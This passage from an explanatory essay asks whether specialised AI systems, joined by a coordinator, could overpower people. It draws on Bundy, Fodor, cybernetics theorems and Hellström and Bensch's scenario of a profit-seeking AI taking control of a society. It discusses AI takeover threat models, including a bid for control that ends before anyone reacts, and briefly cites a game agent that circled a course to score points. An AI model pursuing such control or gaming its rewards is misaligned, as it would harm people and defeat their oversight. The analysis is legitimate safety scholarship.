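# Whether specialised AI systems can be combined into a dangerous whole

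## The argument that specialised AI systems cannot add up to a danger

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the past seventy years have been specialised, performing well on one kind of task and poorly or not at all on others. A chess program, for example, cannot filter spam. Such systems are more commonly called narrow AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, would be able to do the range of intellectual tasks that people can do.

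Some computer scientists and philosophers argue that if every AI system is incompetent outside its own domain, none of them can overpower humanity, since that would take competence in nearly everything. An obvious objection is that engineers can combine specialised systems, so that the output of one serves as the input of another. Human institutions get most of their power by combining specialists in this way. Whether the objection succeeds depends largely on the coordinator, meaning whatever assigns tasks to the specialists, passes results between them and judges the outcome.

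A coordinator may be a person, a program or a model (a program that learned its behaviour from training data, like the language models behind chatbots). The simplest kind is a switch, which only sends each whole task to one specialist, as a telephone menu routes callers to billing or repairs. Tool use is more demanding, because a model has to call outside programs, such as a search engine, a calculator or another model, and act on what they return. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, choosing each one based on earlier results.

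With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Each AI system is a specialist.
2. To overpower people, AI must outdo them in situations that belong to no single domain.
3. Connecting specialists does not fill the gaps between their domains.
4. Filling the gaps takes a coordinator with general understanding, which is the ability to judge new situations across domains, including which facts matter and whether a result makes sense.
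5. No AI has general understanding, and one that had it would already be the AGI in question.

So no combination of specialists, short of an AGI, can overpower people.

The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4. Without them, premise 1 describes only the parts and implies nothing about the whole. If someone did assemble specialised systems into one that outwitted its makers, a defender could use the second half of premise 5 to answer that the coordinator must have had general understanding, so the danger came from an AGI. That answer preserves the argument, but the argument is no longer reassuring, because the combined system would be just as dangerous to the people in its way whichever component was called an AGI. The argument also covers only AI coordinators. A person already has general understanding, and none of the five premises rules out a person directing specialised systems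 against other people.

### Bundy's version

Most of these premises come from Alan Bundy's *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), a short article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Bundy, an AI researcher in Edinburgh, was answering the physicist Stephen Hawking and others who had warned that full AI could end the human race. In the same issue, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) described the scenario behind such warnings, in which machines improve exponentially until they can correct their own defects, and then produce artificial agents that far surpass people in virtually every cognitive domain. This scenario makes Premise 2 plausible, because a machine that surpasses people at only one thing is not yet the kind these warnings describe.

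Bundy thought the scenario rested on a false idea of intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, on which each animal species has its place and AI is steadily climbing. He preferred to think of intelligence as a space with many dimensions, in which AI systems occupy points where no animal has ever been, with very high expertise in very narrow areas and none elsewhere.

Bundy gave four examples. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but could not move the pieces on a physical board. Boss, the Tartan Racing team's driverless car, won a 2007 contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA but could only drive. Watson, also from IBM, beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 at the board game Go in March 2016, but it too needed a person to play its moves on the board. IBM was already adapting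 Watson's method to healthcare, publishing and a talking toy, but Bundy pointed out that each resulting system was also specialised.

Bundy thought AGI was distant, though not impossible in principle, partly because common-sense reasoning remained unsolved and partly because he had lived through too many cycles of AI hype to expect more from the latest one.

Bundy gave the idea of combining specialists one sentence. He wrote that a "Big Switch" could direct each task to the appropriate narrow system, but that researchers generally regard this as inadequate because it lacks the integration of several cognitive processes that people manage routinely. For example, a patient might ask whether to drive to hospital through a snowstorm. A switch has to send the question to either the medical system or the driving system, but a sensible answer has to draw on both. The objection is sound against a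 switch, but a switch is the weakest kind of coordinator, and Bundy offered no argument about stronger ones, such as a program that breaks a task into pieces and passes partial results back and forth. He only implied premise 4, that nothing short of general understanding will do.

In a later exchange of letters in the magazine, a reader, Myriam Abramson, objected that the narrowness of four well-known programs did not make smart machines safe. She imagined general intelligence spread through communication networks, computer interfaces and tens of millions of connected devices. Bundy replied that AI is narrow because nobody has yet achieved AGI, and not merely because designers chose to keep it narrow. He added that her reaction illustrated how easily people extrapolate from spectacular success in one area to success everywhere. His reply answers the point about design but does not address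 her point about networks.

Bundy himself expected a coalition of systems to automate work, with each system handling one narrowly defined task. People would have to orchestrate the coalition, recognise when a task was beyond a system's abilities and deal with those "edge cases" themselves. He came closest to stating premise 4 here, in leaving the coordinator's tasks to people.

Bundy did take seriously the threat from machines that are too dumb. People watch a program beat everyone at Go, assume it is clever in other ways, and then rely on such systems for tasks those systems do badly. A diagnosis program, for example, might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it does not cover. Bundy held that such errors endanger individuals, not humanity. The one exception he allowed was that a dumb machine could threaten humanity if people were stupid enough to let it unleash weapons of mass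 destruction by itself.

His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed in 1983. Satellite sensors would detect a Soviet missile launch, and x-ray lasers would destroy the missiles within seconds, too fast for any person to intervene. Bundy and other computer scientists argued that the most likely outcome was a false alarm that started the war the system was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for attacks, and each time a person had been there to stop the retaliation.

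This concession is larger than Bundy made it look, because the planned defence was itself a combination of specialised systems, with the sensors' output serving as the lasers' input. A sensor that mistakes the moon for a missile harms nobody by itself. It becomes dangerous when someone connects it to a weapon and removes the person who would have caught the mistake. The combined system is dangerous because it lacks general understanding.

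Premise 1 described the AI of its time. Bundy himself expected the areas of competence to widen gradually and the areas of dumbness to shrink without ever disappearing. As of 2026, single models cover so many kinds of task that the premise is in dispute. A commentary in *Nature* declares that AGI has already arrived, which Salvaggio (2026) contests in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*.

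### The claim that AGI is impossible

Bundy thought premise 5 was true for the foreseeable future. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that it will always be true. They define an AGI as an AI that is at least as intelligent as humans, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as humans do. They argue that the only way to engineer one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave. Such models, they say, cannot exist for complex systems such as the brain, so nobody can build an AGI.

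Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" and "impossible" in technical senses. A complex system gains and loses elements and shifts its boundaries over time, draws on a source of energy that keeps it from settling into equilibrium, and turns tiny differences in its starting conditions into large ones later. The weather and the stock market are standard examples. When Landgrebe and Smith call AGI impossible, they mean that faster computers would not help, just as faster computers would not help someone write an algorithm for a problem that mathematicians have proved to have none. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and they think even the general cognitive performance of a crow is out of reach.

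A second stage of the argument concerns the "Singularity", the point after which the development of AI would become irreversible and uncontrollable. To get there, an AI would have to be able to build another more intelligent than itself. At first it would need human help, so it would have to persuade people to work towards a series of highly complex goals. They argue that only an AGI could do this, so the Singularity is impossible as well. This supports premise 2 with a reason that Bundy's article lacks, which is that an AI seeking power needs people's cooperation at first, and winning them over to a complicated plan does not fall within one domain. But this reason applies only to the Singularity, and an AI could do a great deal of damage, or gain a great deal of power, without designing its own successor.

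The philosopher Jonathan Simon, in his *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, doubts the first stage. His first objection is that people live among hurricanes and stock markets, and their best tools for dealing with hurricanes are computer models that are often wrong. If such rough models are good enough for coping, an AI can cope with rough models too. If they are not, people cannot cope either, and the standard for AGI is one that humans fail. His second objection is that emulating a kind of system does not require predicting a particular instance of it exactly. A forecaster who cannot predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land can still build a model that behaves as hurricanes in general do. Similarly, an AGI would need human-level intelligence but would not have to replicate anybody's brain. Simon does not claim to have shown that AGI is possible, and he agrees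 with the book about the limits of the AI systems of his day.

His second objection matters more for combinations, because a coalition of specialists is not an emulation of a brain. The proof covers such a coalition only if the step that excludes every other route to AGI holds, and Landgrebe and Smith defend that step separately from their mathematics of complex systems. A reader could accept their conclusions about modelling the brain and still wonder whether a network of programs not modelled on one could reach AGI. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument in the second edition and now apply it to large language models such as ChatGPT.

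One reply to the book accepts its mathematics but disputes the claim in its title that machines will never rule the world. AGI may well be impossible, but it is far from clear that ruling the world takes general intelligence, and the record of some human rulers suggests that it does not. Machines could also come to rule in a less literal sense, as people stop practising their own skills and lose the habit of checking. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when its satellite navigation antenna failed. The equipment kept supplying positions, which were now wrong, and the ship drifted off course for about thirty hours. An officer missed an important buoy but trusted the instruments anyway, and the ship ran onto a sandbank. The crew had in effect handed the job of knowing where they were to the equipment, without any machine seizing control.

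Milton Mueller, who works on public policy at Georgia Tech, later restated the case for calm in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. According to Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, the paper treats AI as a collection of specific applications that existing laws already govern. For example, medical regulators oversee AI in medicine, and copyright law applies to data scraping. Mueller regards AGI as an unscientific myth that rests on three fallacies: that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general, that machines have desires or a drive for self-preservation, and that skill at calculation brings unlimited physical power.

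Only the first of these concerns the gaps between specialists. The other two would apply even to a fairly general system, so Mueller doesn't need premise 4. The phrase about a collection of applications is weaker support than it seems, because it describes how lawmakers encounter AI, one sector at a time, and the applications can still exchange data. If an application in one sector sent data to an application in another, each sector's regulator would see only one of the two.

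### Three meanings of "dangerous"

The writers on both sides use "danger" for different things, and the five premises bear on each of them differently.

The argument does not rule out serious harm within one domain, which a system can do either because it is bad at its task or because it is good at a harmful one. Premise 1 guarantees only that the system is weak in other domains, and premises 2 to 5 are about situations that cross domains. Ruling out such harm requires a further premise, that the damage a specialised system can do in its own field stays small. Bundy relied on something like this premise when he wrote that dumb machines threaten individuals and not humanity, but his own example of the missile defence is an exception.

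The argument was made to rule out a coordinated bid for control, in which one AI system or several working together seek power over people across many fields, against resistance. It needs all five premises to do this. If some AI is not a specialist, the argument fails from the start. If a few domains were enough for control (finance and computer security, say), premise 2 would be false. If an ordinary program could bridge the gaps well enough for the purpose, premise 4 would be false and premise 5 would no longer matter.

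The remaining danger is the breakdown of a system that people depend on. This can happen without anyone wanting it or outwitting anyone, so premises 2, 4 and 5 do not rule it out. Premises 1 and 3 support the case for this danger, because one would expect specialised systems to fail together if they cannot take account of anything outside their own domains and their connections do not fill the gaps. Bundy mentioned the 2010 flash crash, a sudden collapse in financial markets, as a warning of this kind. Landgrebe and Smith quote the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who considers talk of robot overlords a distraction from software that is not smart enough to avoid wreaking havoc on human institutions. Both works set out to calm fears of AI, but their reassurance covers only the bid for control.

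### What a coordinator may need to know

Premise 4 treats general understanding as one thing. But Bundy's list of the jobs left for people suggests that a coordinator may need three kinds of knowledge, which require quite different amounts of understanding.

To orchestrate a coalition, a coordinator needs information about what each system can do. Supplying it can be quite simple. An engineer who understands the tasks can write down in advance which system handles chess and which handles driving, and a switch can then follow the list without understanding either task and without further help from the engineer.

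Recognising when a system is out of its depth requires knowing whether its results are right, which is harder in some domains than in others. The rules of chess determine whether a move is legal and who has won, but a wrong diagnosis may look exactly like a correct one to anyone who is not a doctor. Neuroscience News reports an easily checked case in which an AI playing a boat-racing video game collected more points by circling the course than by racing. Anyone watching the boat would notice. Mueller argues that programmers can fix such faults, but they can do so only after somebody notices them. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* missed the error even though they had a buoy to check against.

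Bundy wanted designers to give every AI system an internal model of its own scope, so that it would warn users when they took it beyond its competence. If these warnings were reliable, a coordinator could act on them and would need less understanding of its own, which weakens premise 4 of his argument. How much this weakens the premise is uncertain, because a specialist may need some grasp of what lies outside its field to recognise an unfamiliar case, and that would make it slightly less specialised.

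Premise 4 is most plausible for edge cases, which require knowing what to do in a new situation. No list covers the case, and a specialist's warning that it can't handle the case does not include a plan. Landgrebe and Smith make the related point that AlphaGo's engineers framed the problem and prepared the examples, and that the program could not find another problem for itself.

A coordinator may need none of this knowledge to carry out a harmful act within one domain, as with a laser that fires whenever a sensor detects a launch. Breakdowns tend to happen where the ability to check results or to handle the unexpected is missing. A bid for control seems to require all three kinds of knowledge, because people who resist will keep creating situations that nobody listed in advance. However, the number of new situations depends on the plan. A struggle that lasted for years would present them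 every day, but one that ended before anyone reacted would present very few, and a coordinator could get through it with much less understanding than is required under premise 4.

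## Why a coordinator might need general understanding

Bundy implied premise 4, that filling the gaps between specialists takes general understanding, but he never argued for it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor did, in two books about the human mind. He thought that the mind contains many specialists but that something else must do its reasoning. Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a desired state, also supports the premise with theorems about what a controller must contain. Fodor's argument is more troubling for anyone who hopes to build a coordinator easily, though it is not a proof. The theorems are proved, but they require a controller to contain much less than general understanding.

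### Fodor on modules

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor described a module as a mental system with most of nine features, such as fast, automatic operation and a narrow subject matter. He considered one of the nine, informational encapsulation, more or less essential. It means that a module processing its input can use its own store of information, but nothing else the mind knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer as the classic illustration. In the Müller-Lyer, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point inwards and those on the other outwards. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system has no access to the measurement.

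Fodor thought that perception and language were modular. He thought that what he called central systems, which are used to form beliefs and make decisions from the output of perception, were not modular.

Fodor argued by analogy with science, where any fact may turn out to bear on any other, a property he called isotropy. In the nineteenth century, for example, physicists' estimates of the sun's age seemed to leave too little time for evolution. Fodor also held that people judge each belief against the whole of what they believe. A theory is simple, or plausible, or a small departure from accepted views, only in relation to everything else they believe. He called this property "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine. An encapsulated system cannot use relevant facts held elsewhere in the mind, or weigh a belief against all the rest. So a module cannot do the work of forming beliefs, or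 of making plans, which rest on beliefs.

In the earlier example of the patient who might drive to hospital through a snowstorm, a program could combine the answers of the medical and driving systems. But the best answer might still depend on whether the patient's neighbour is a nurse, or whether the hospital moved its emergency department last month. Neither system checks for such facts, and no engineer could list them all beforehand.

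This difficulty is closely related to the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 for programs that reason in formal logic. If a program moves a cup, it has to infer that the cup is now somewhere else, and also that the walls are the same colour and the door is still shut. If it needs a separate rule for everything each action leaves unchanged, the list of rules soon becomes unmanageable. Logicians have since found compact ways to write the rules, but these don't solve the wider problem that Fodor and other philosophers called by the same name. When something happens, a thinker has to revise the beliefs it affects without checking every other belief to confirm that it is unaffected. If anything may be relevant to anything else, the thinker can't safely limit its checks to a fixed set of beliefs.

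In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor treated this as the chief obstacle to explaining thought as computation. He had already proposed, half in jest, a first law of the non-existence of cognitive science, under which the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. If he was right, most of the difficulty of building general intelligence lies in building the coordinator. Adding specialists does not reduce that difficulty and may increase it, because each new specialist's results might be relevant to the others' work.

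Ordinary thinking is probably less global than science, but the argument only needs it to be fairly global, which is hard to deny. A stronger objection comes from the philosopher Richard Samuels, who pointed out, while discussing a different argument, that a system can have access to an entire database without reading all of it. People deciding whether to cross a road consult only the small part of their knowledge that seems relevant, and they are sometimes wrong. A coordinator could do the same, and its success would depend on how well it guessed what was relevant. Fodor showed that encapsulated specialists do not supply this skill, but not that a machine cannot acquire it or that a coordinator must have as much of it as a person has.

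### Minds made entirely of modules

Some researchers think Fodor was wrong to suppose that reasoning needs anything besides specialists. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which can think. One of his examples is a child stacking blocks. A process called Builder starts other processes, which begin the tower, add blocks to it and decide when it is finished. The process that adds blocks relies in turn on others that find a block, grasp it and put it in place. Builder only turns other processes on and off and cannot see or grasp anything itself, yet together the processes build towers. On Minsky's account, a coordinator can be as simple as the processes it coordinates, and general thought would only require enough layers of them. However, he offered the account as a way of thinking about minds, and stacking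 blocks is very different from deciding what to believe.

A similar view, massive modularity, came from evolutionary psychologists, who kept Fodor's modules and extended them to the reasoning he had excluded. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* notes that his work was especially influential among them. The philosopher Peter Carruthers gave the fullest defence of massive modularity in 2006.

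Carruthers argued that complex organisms evolve piece by piece, so natural selection must be able to change one part of the mind without disturbing the rest. Critics answered that many biological traits do not vary independently. Having two lungs, for instance, depends on the same developmental mechanisms as the left–right symmetry of the whole body. Carruthers also argued that a mind whose parts could all consult everything would never finish a calculation. Samuels's point about databases was a reply to this argument. The psychological evidence gives Carruthers little support either. People who do well at one kind of high-level thinking tend to do well at others, which suggests a general mechanism, although modules that share parts would produce the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that compelling general arguments for massive modularity are hard to find.

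Carruthers also had to loosen the definition of a module. His modules may use some outside information, as long as they cannot use all of it, so they are not encapsulated by Fodor's standard. Fodor's argument therefore still holds for modules as Fodor defined them. The looser definition may be more relevant to AI, since a medical program that receives road reports is still a specialist.

Fodor's later objection to massive modularity applies directly to combined AI systems. If every part of the mind is specialised, something has to send each perception to the right specialist. Whatever does this must deal with perceptions of every kind, so it cannot be specialised itself. Bundy complained that a switch does too little, but Fodor's objection implies that even a switch would have to be general, at least when tasks arrive without labels. A program can route a chess position by rule because the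 position has a recognisable format, but the patient's question about the snowstorm has no obvious feature that identifies which systems should handle it.

The psychologist Clark Barrett replied in 2005 with a design that has no router. The low-level systems put their results into a shared workspace, and each specialist reacts only to results that fit it, much as an enzyme binds only to molecules of a matching shape. But two specialists may react to the same result and produce opposite recommendations, and the fit between specialist and result does not determine which recommendation is right.

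Defenders of massive modularity also have to explain how a thought can combine material from different domains. Carruthers suggested that language combines it, because one sentence can mention both the patient's chest pain and the ice on the road. AI systems that exchange text also have this common format. But premise 4 is about judging which fact outweighs the other, which is harder than putting both in the same sentence.

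If massive modularity is true, the human mind is a counterexample to premise 3, since connecting specialists did fill the gaps between them. A defender of Bundy's argument could again reply that the whole is then an AGI, but would have to give up the claim that a coordinator must have the understanding. Massive modularity does not show that engineers can get the same result by connecting whatever specialists are available. On Carruthers's account, the parts of the mind evolved together over a very long time, whereas a chess program and a diagnosis program can be developed independently.

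### How many responses a controller needs

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he used the word "variety" for the number of different states something can be in. He also stated a law of requisite variety, which relates the variety of disturbances to the variety of a regulator's responses.

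Suppose a disturbance can push the hand of a clock to any of the 12 hours. A regulator can leave the hand where it is or move it forward one or two hours, and its job is to make the hand finish in the same place as often as possible. If the hand is at 1 or 2, the regulator can move it to 3, and if it is already at 3, the regulator can leave it there. If it treats the other hours the same way, the hand always finishes at 3, 6, 9 or 12, so 3 responses reduce 12 disturbances to 4 outcomes.

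No rule can leave fewer than 4 outcomes. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, the regulator has to use at least one response for 4 or more disturbances, and the same movement starting from 4 different hours ends at 4 different hours. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby also wrote the law with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. Here the disturbances have about 3.58 bits of variety and the responses can remove about 1.58, which leaves 2 bits, or 4 outcomes.

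The law applies only if, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The three movements of the clock hand meet this condition. A lever that returned the hand to 12 from any position would not, and a regulator with that lever as its only response could hold the hand at 12 for ever.

The law applies regardless of how much a coordinator understands. A genius who could move the hand by only zero, one or two hours would still face four outcomes, and a table with twelve lines does as well as the genius. Additional specialists give a coordinator additional responses, and the law sets a minimum for those. People who resist an AI would create many different disturbances, so a coordinator with few responses would lose control of many of them. The exception is an action that works like the lever. An attacker who cuts off a city's electricity does not need a separate response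 to everything the residents might have done with it.

### The good regulator theorem

Ashby's law is about the number of responses a regulator has, not how it chooses among them. Fourteen years later, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), he and the engineer Roger Conant claimed to have shown that the choice requires a model of the system being regulated. Designers of complex controllers often began by building such a model, for instance of the traffic around an airport, but they regarded it as optional. Conant and Ashby thought the result would also apply to the brain, which must model its surroundings to keep its owner alive efficiently.

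In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a system is in some state S, which varies at random. A regulator responds with an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. At the airport, S would include the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, and R would be the control tower's response. Conant and Ashby called regulation successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero when the outcome is always the same.

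Their proof starts with a regulator that sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. One of these outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. If the regulator always chose the action that leads to it in that state, the outcomes would be less spread out and the entropy would fall, so the original regulator was not the best possible. Under the best regulator, then, each state of the system leads to a single outcome. Such a regulator could still choose at random between two actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby set this aside as needless complexity. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has exactly one action for each state, which makes R a function of S.

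*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* illustrates this with a system that has three equally likely states. In one of them, the regulator chooses its action by tossing a coin, so the usual outcome occurs with probability 5/6 and another with probability 1/6, giving an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the regulator instead always picks the better action in that state, the usual outcome becomes certain and the entropy falls to zero.

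The result is sound up to this point, but Conant and Ashby then described the function from S to R as a model of the system. But a function can be constant. If the clock has a lever that returns its hand to 12, the simplest perfect regulator pulls the lever every hour, and nobody could learn anything about the hand's position by watching the regulator. *A Straightforward Explanation* rejects the idea that such a regulator is a model. It also points out that low entropy doesn't guarantee good regulation, since a thermostat that keeps a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit has very low entropy. Even the twelve-line table is a poor model, because it contains an action for each hour but no prediction of the action's effect.

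The blogger johnswentworth (2023) was harsher in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calling the paper's title and summary possibly the most misleading on any mathematics paper. According to a comment under that post, the mathematician John Baez got stuck reading the paper because its hypotheses and conclusion were unclear, and he worked out his own version. Conant and Ashby's title also leaves out their own qualification that a regulator can be just as successful without being a model, though it will be more complicated than it needs to be.

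Several people have tried to repair the theorem. The original assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system perfectly, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to regulators with imperfect knowledge. johnswentworth showed that an information bottleneck can force a regulator to build a real model. Roughly, if a regulator has limited memory and must store what it has observed before it finds out which task it will face, it does best by storing a summary of the system that would serve for any of the tasks. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that many artificial creatures perform tasks with no apparent model inside them. It proves that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model, but the model may be trivial.

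The 1970 theorem on its own therefore gives premise 4 very little support. A coordinator that had to hold one quantity steady could do it with a lookup table. The repaired version of the theorem that relies on a bottleneck is more promising, because there the need for a model comes from having to handle varied tasks, as a coordinator of specialists would.

### Agents that can reach many goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. He thought a robot that keeps observing its surroundings and reacting to them can behave intelligently without any internal representation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this cannot work for an agent with general abilities, at least in a simple kind of environment.

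A world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. In the theorem, it is an estimate of the probability of each possible next state, given any current state and action. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the current state completely and does not choose its actions at random. People can give it goals such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, and can combine these into sequences or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth, written n, is the length of its longest sequence.

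Richens and colleagues did not assume that the agent reasons, or that it has any particular design. They assumed only that it is competent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, so δ is a measure of how far it falls short. They then showed that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate each probability p in the environment with an error of at most

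√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If p is one half and the agent does as well as possible on goals of depth 51, the error is at most 0.1. The same bound holds for an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate on goals of depth 101. So an agent that often fails must still contain an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a repair robot has a procedure that works 70 per cent of the time. Before trying it ten times, the robot presses one of two buttons. The first commits it to succeeding at most k times, and the second commits it to succeeding more than k times. A robot that chooses well presses the second button when k is 6 or less and the first when k is 7 or more, and an observer can infer from this switch that the procedure works about 70 per cent of the time. More attempts make the estimate more precise. A robot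 that chooses less well will switch somewhere near the right point, which still narrows the success rate to a range. If an observer can work out the probabilities from the robot's choices, the robot must have contained that information.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

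A short-sighted agent, whose goals all concern the state immediately after its first action, only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even roughly. The argument for general understanding therefore doesn't apply to a switch, whose work is over once it has sent off the task, or to any harmful system that reacts to one signal with one action, as the planned missile defence would have done. Even a far-sighted agent may know nothing about very rare events, because a mistake about them hardly affects its success rate.

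The theorem shows that the model exists, but not that the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since relaxed some of the assumptions. An agent that sometimes chooses at random must still contain a model, though a less accurate one, if δ is below one half. Cifuentes also extended the result to agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment, and to agents that can reach far fewer kinds of goal.

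This result could support Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that nobody can build good enough models of complex systems. Richens and colleagues infer that training a general agent for the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. But the formula also gives a more exact version of Simon's reply that rough models may be good enough for coping. How rough they can be depends on how long the agent's goals are and how often it is allowed to fail.

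### What a coordinator has to model

The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to an agent's choices as a whole, whatever its internal structure. If a combination of specialists can reach varied goals that take many steps, the combination contains a world model, but that model may be in the coordinator, in the specialists or spread across both. The theorem therefore doesn't support premise 4's claim that the understanding is in the coordinator.

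One can also treat the coordinator as the agent and the specialists as part of its surroundings. The coordinator then acts by assigning tasks, waiting for results or ordering checks, and it must predict what will come back. This still requires a model, but a much smaller one than a model of everything the specialists know. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

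A manager can be in charge of building a bridge without being able to do the engineers' calculations. She knows that the structural engineer usually takes two weeks, that steel ordered before the soil survey is often the wrong kind, and that a second engineer catches most of the first one's mistakes. From this she can predict what will happen if she starts the foundations in March. None of this is knowledge of structures or soil, and she would do worse than the engineers at each of their tasks, but together they build a bridge that neither she nor any single engineer could have built alone.

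A human coordinator is most vulnerable where she cannot see the state of the project. She cannot check a load calculation herself, so she has to pay for a second engineer or a test with loaded lorries. These checks let her rely on knowing who or what is reliable instead of knowing the subject. A program could also keep records of such checks and learn from them which specialists to trust with which tasks.

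But the manager is also a person, so the comparison makes any program that might replace her look more capable than it is. When workers find protected bats under the old bridge, she sees at once that the demolition may have to be postponed, although nothing in her schedule is about bats. Fodor had this kind of case in mind. It cannot arise in the theorem's environment, where the list of states is complete from the start. A program might get by with a rule for messages it does not recognise, such as stopping work and asking someone. That could be enough on a building site, where the worst result is usually a delay, but it would be much less useful to a coordinator whose opponents gained from every delay.

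## Hellström and Bensch's scenario of control without understanding

Hellström and Bensch, two computer scientists at Umeå University in Sweden, deny premise 4. In *Apocalypse now* (2022), they argued that an AI system could gain control of much of a society long before anyone builds an AGI, and without understanding what it was doing. Their three-page essay appeared in an opinion column of the journal *AI & Society*. It contains no data, and they offered its central story as an illustration rather than a forecast.

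Hellström and Bensch's scenario has three requirements. The system must already affect the world in some way. It must have a basic ability to discover causal relationships and use them to reach its goal. It must also have access to a relevant model of the world where it can experiment to find those relationships. Hellström and Bensch thought that many systems already met the first requirement, from industrial robots to the programs that influence what people buy and whom they date. The second was still a research problem, because most AI tools could not reliably tell causes from correlations. For the third, they proposed the metaverse, a loose name for simulated 3D worlds where people play, meet and do business through avatars.

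The essay describes a single AI system, but Hellström also considered a combination of systems. He gave a talk with almost the same title at Umeå University in spring 2022. In an abstract on the university's video site, apparently for that talk, he asked whether it could be enough to combine a few AI systems in a "master AI system" that detects and exploits causal relations. The master system would coordinate the others and would only need to know which actions have which effects.

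### Correlation and intervention

Hellström and Bensch explain causal discovery with the example of a grocery store that records its daily ice cream sales and electricity use. Both rise on hot days, so a program that reads the records will find that they are correlated, even though using more electricity does not increase ice cream sales.

Suppose that half of all days are hot, and that the store sells 200 ice creams on a hot day and 100 on a cool one. If electricity use is high only on hot days, the records show average sales of 200 on high-electricity days and 100 on the rest. Now suppose the manager tosses a coin every morning and switches on extra lights if it lands heads. The coin has nothing to do with the weather, so about half of the brightly lit days are hot, and average sales on those days are 150. Average sales on the other days are 150 too. The computer scientist Judea Pearl,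 who has called for a "causal revolution" in AI, writes the difference as follows:

E(sales | high electricity) = 200, but E(sales | do(high electricity)) = 150.

E stands for the average, and "do" means that somebody set the electricity use instead of just observing it.

Neither the manager nor a computer needs a theory of ice cream to run this test. This is good support for Hellström and Bensch, because a randomised experiment gives the right answer even when the experimenter doesn't know why it is right. Websites constantly run such experiments, called A/B tests, in which the company shows randomly chosen users a different version of a page and compares their behaviour with everyone else's.

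The delivery company Instacart ran real experiments on grocery shoppers to help retailers learn what prices customers would accept, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Groundwork Collaborative's *New Report Exposes Instacart’s Hidden Price Games* (2025) identifies the pricing software as Eversight. Investigators had 437 shoppers in four American cities put the same items in their online carts. Nearly 75 per cent of the items appeared at more than one price, with gaps of up to 23 per cent, according to Tom's Guide's *Massive report discovers Instacart charges different prices at the same stores*. TechSpot's *Instacart's algorithm is quietly charging people different prices for the same groceries* reports Instacart's reply that the tests were limited, short-term and randomised. Instacart ended the tests 13 days after the investigators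 published.

Such tests can measure how a higher price changes what people buy, but not how shoppers would react to learning about the tests, because the shoppers don't know they are in one. A causal rule holds for the conditions of the experiment, and an experimenter who doesn't know why it holds has little idea under what other conditions it would fail.

### From recommendations to the electricity supply

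The AI system in Hellström and Bensch's story has the goal of maximising its company's profits. It starts by recommending purchases, as many systems already do. Then it uses causal relationships it has found in the metaverse to create virtual influencers, who market products and win over potential buyers.

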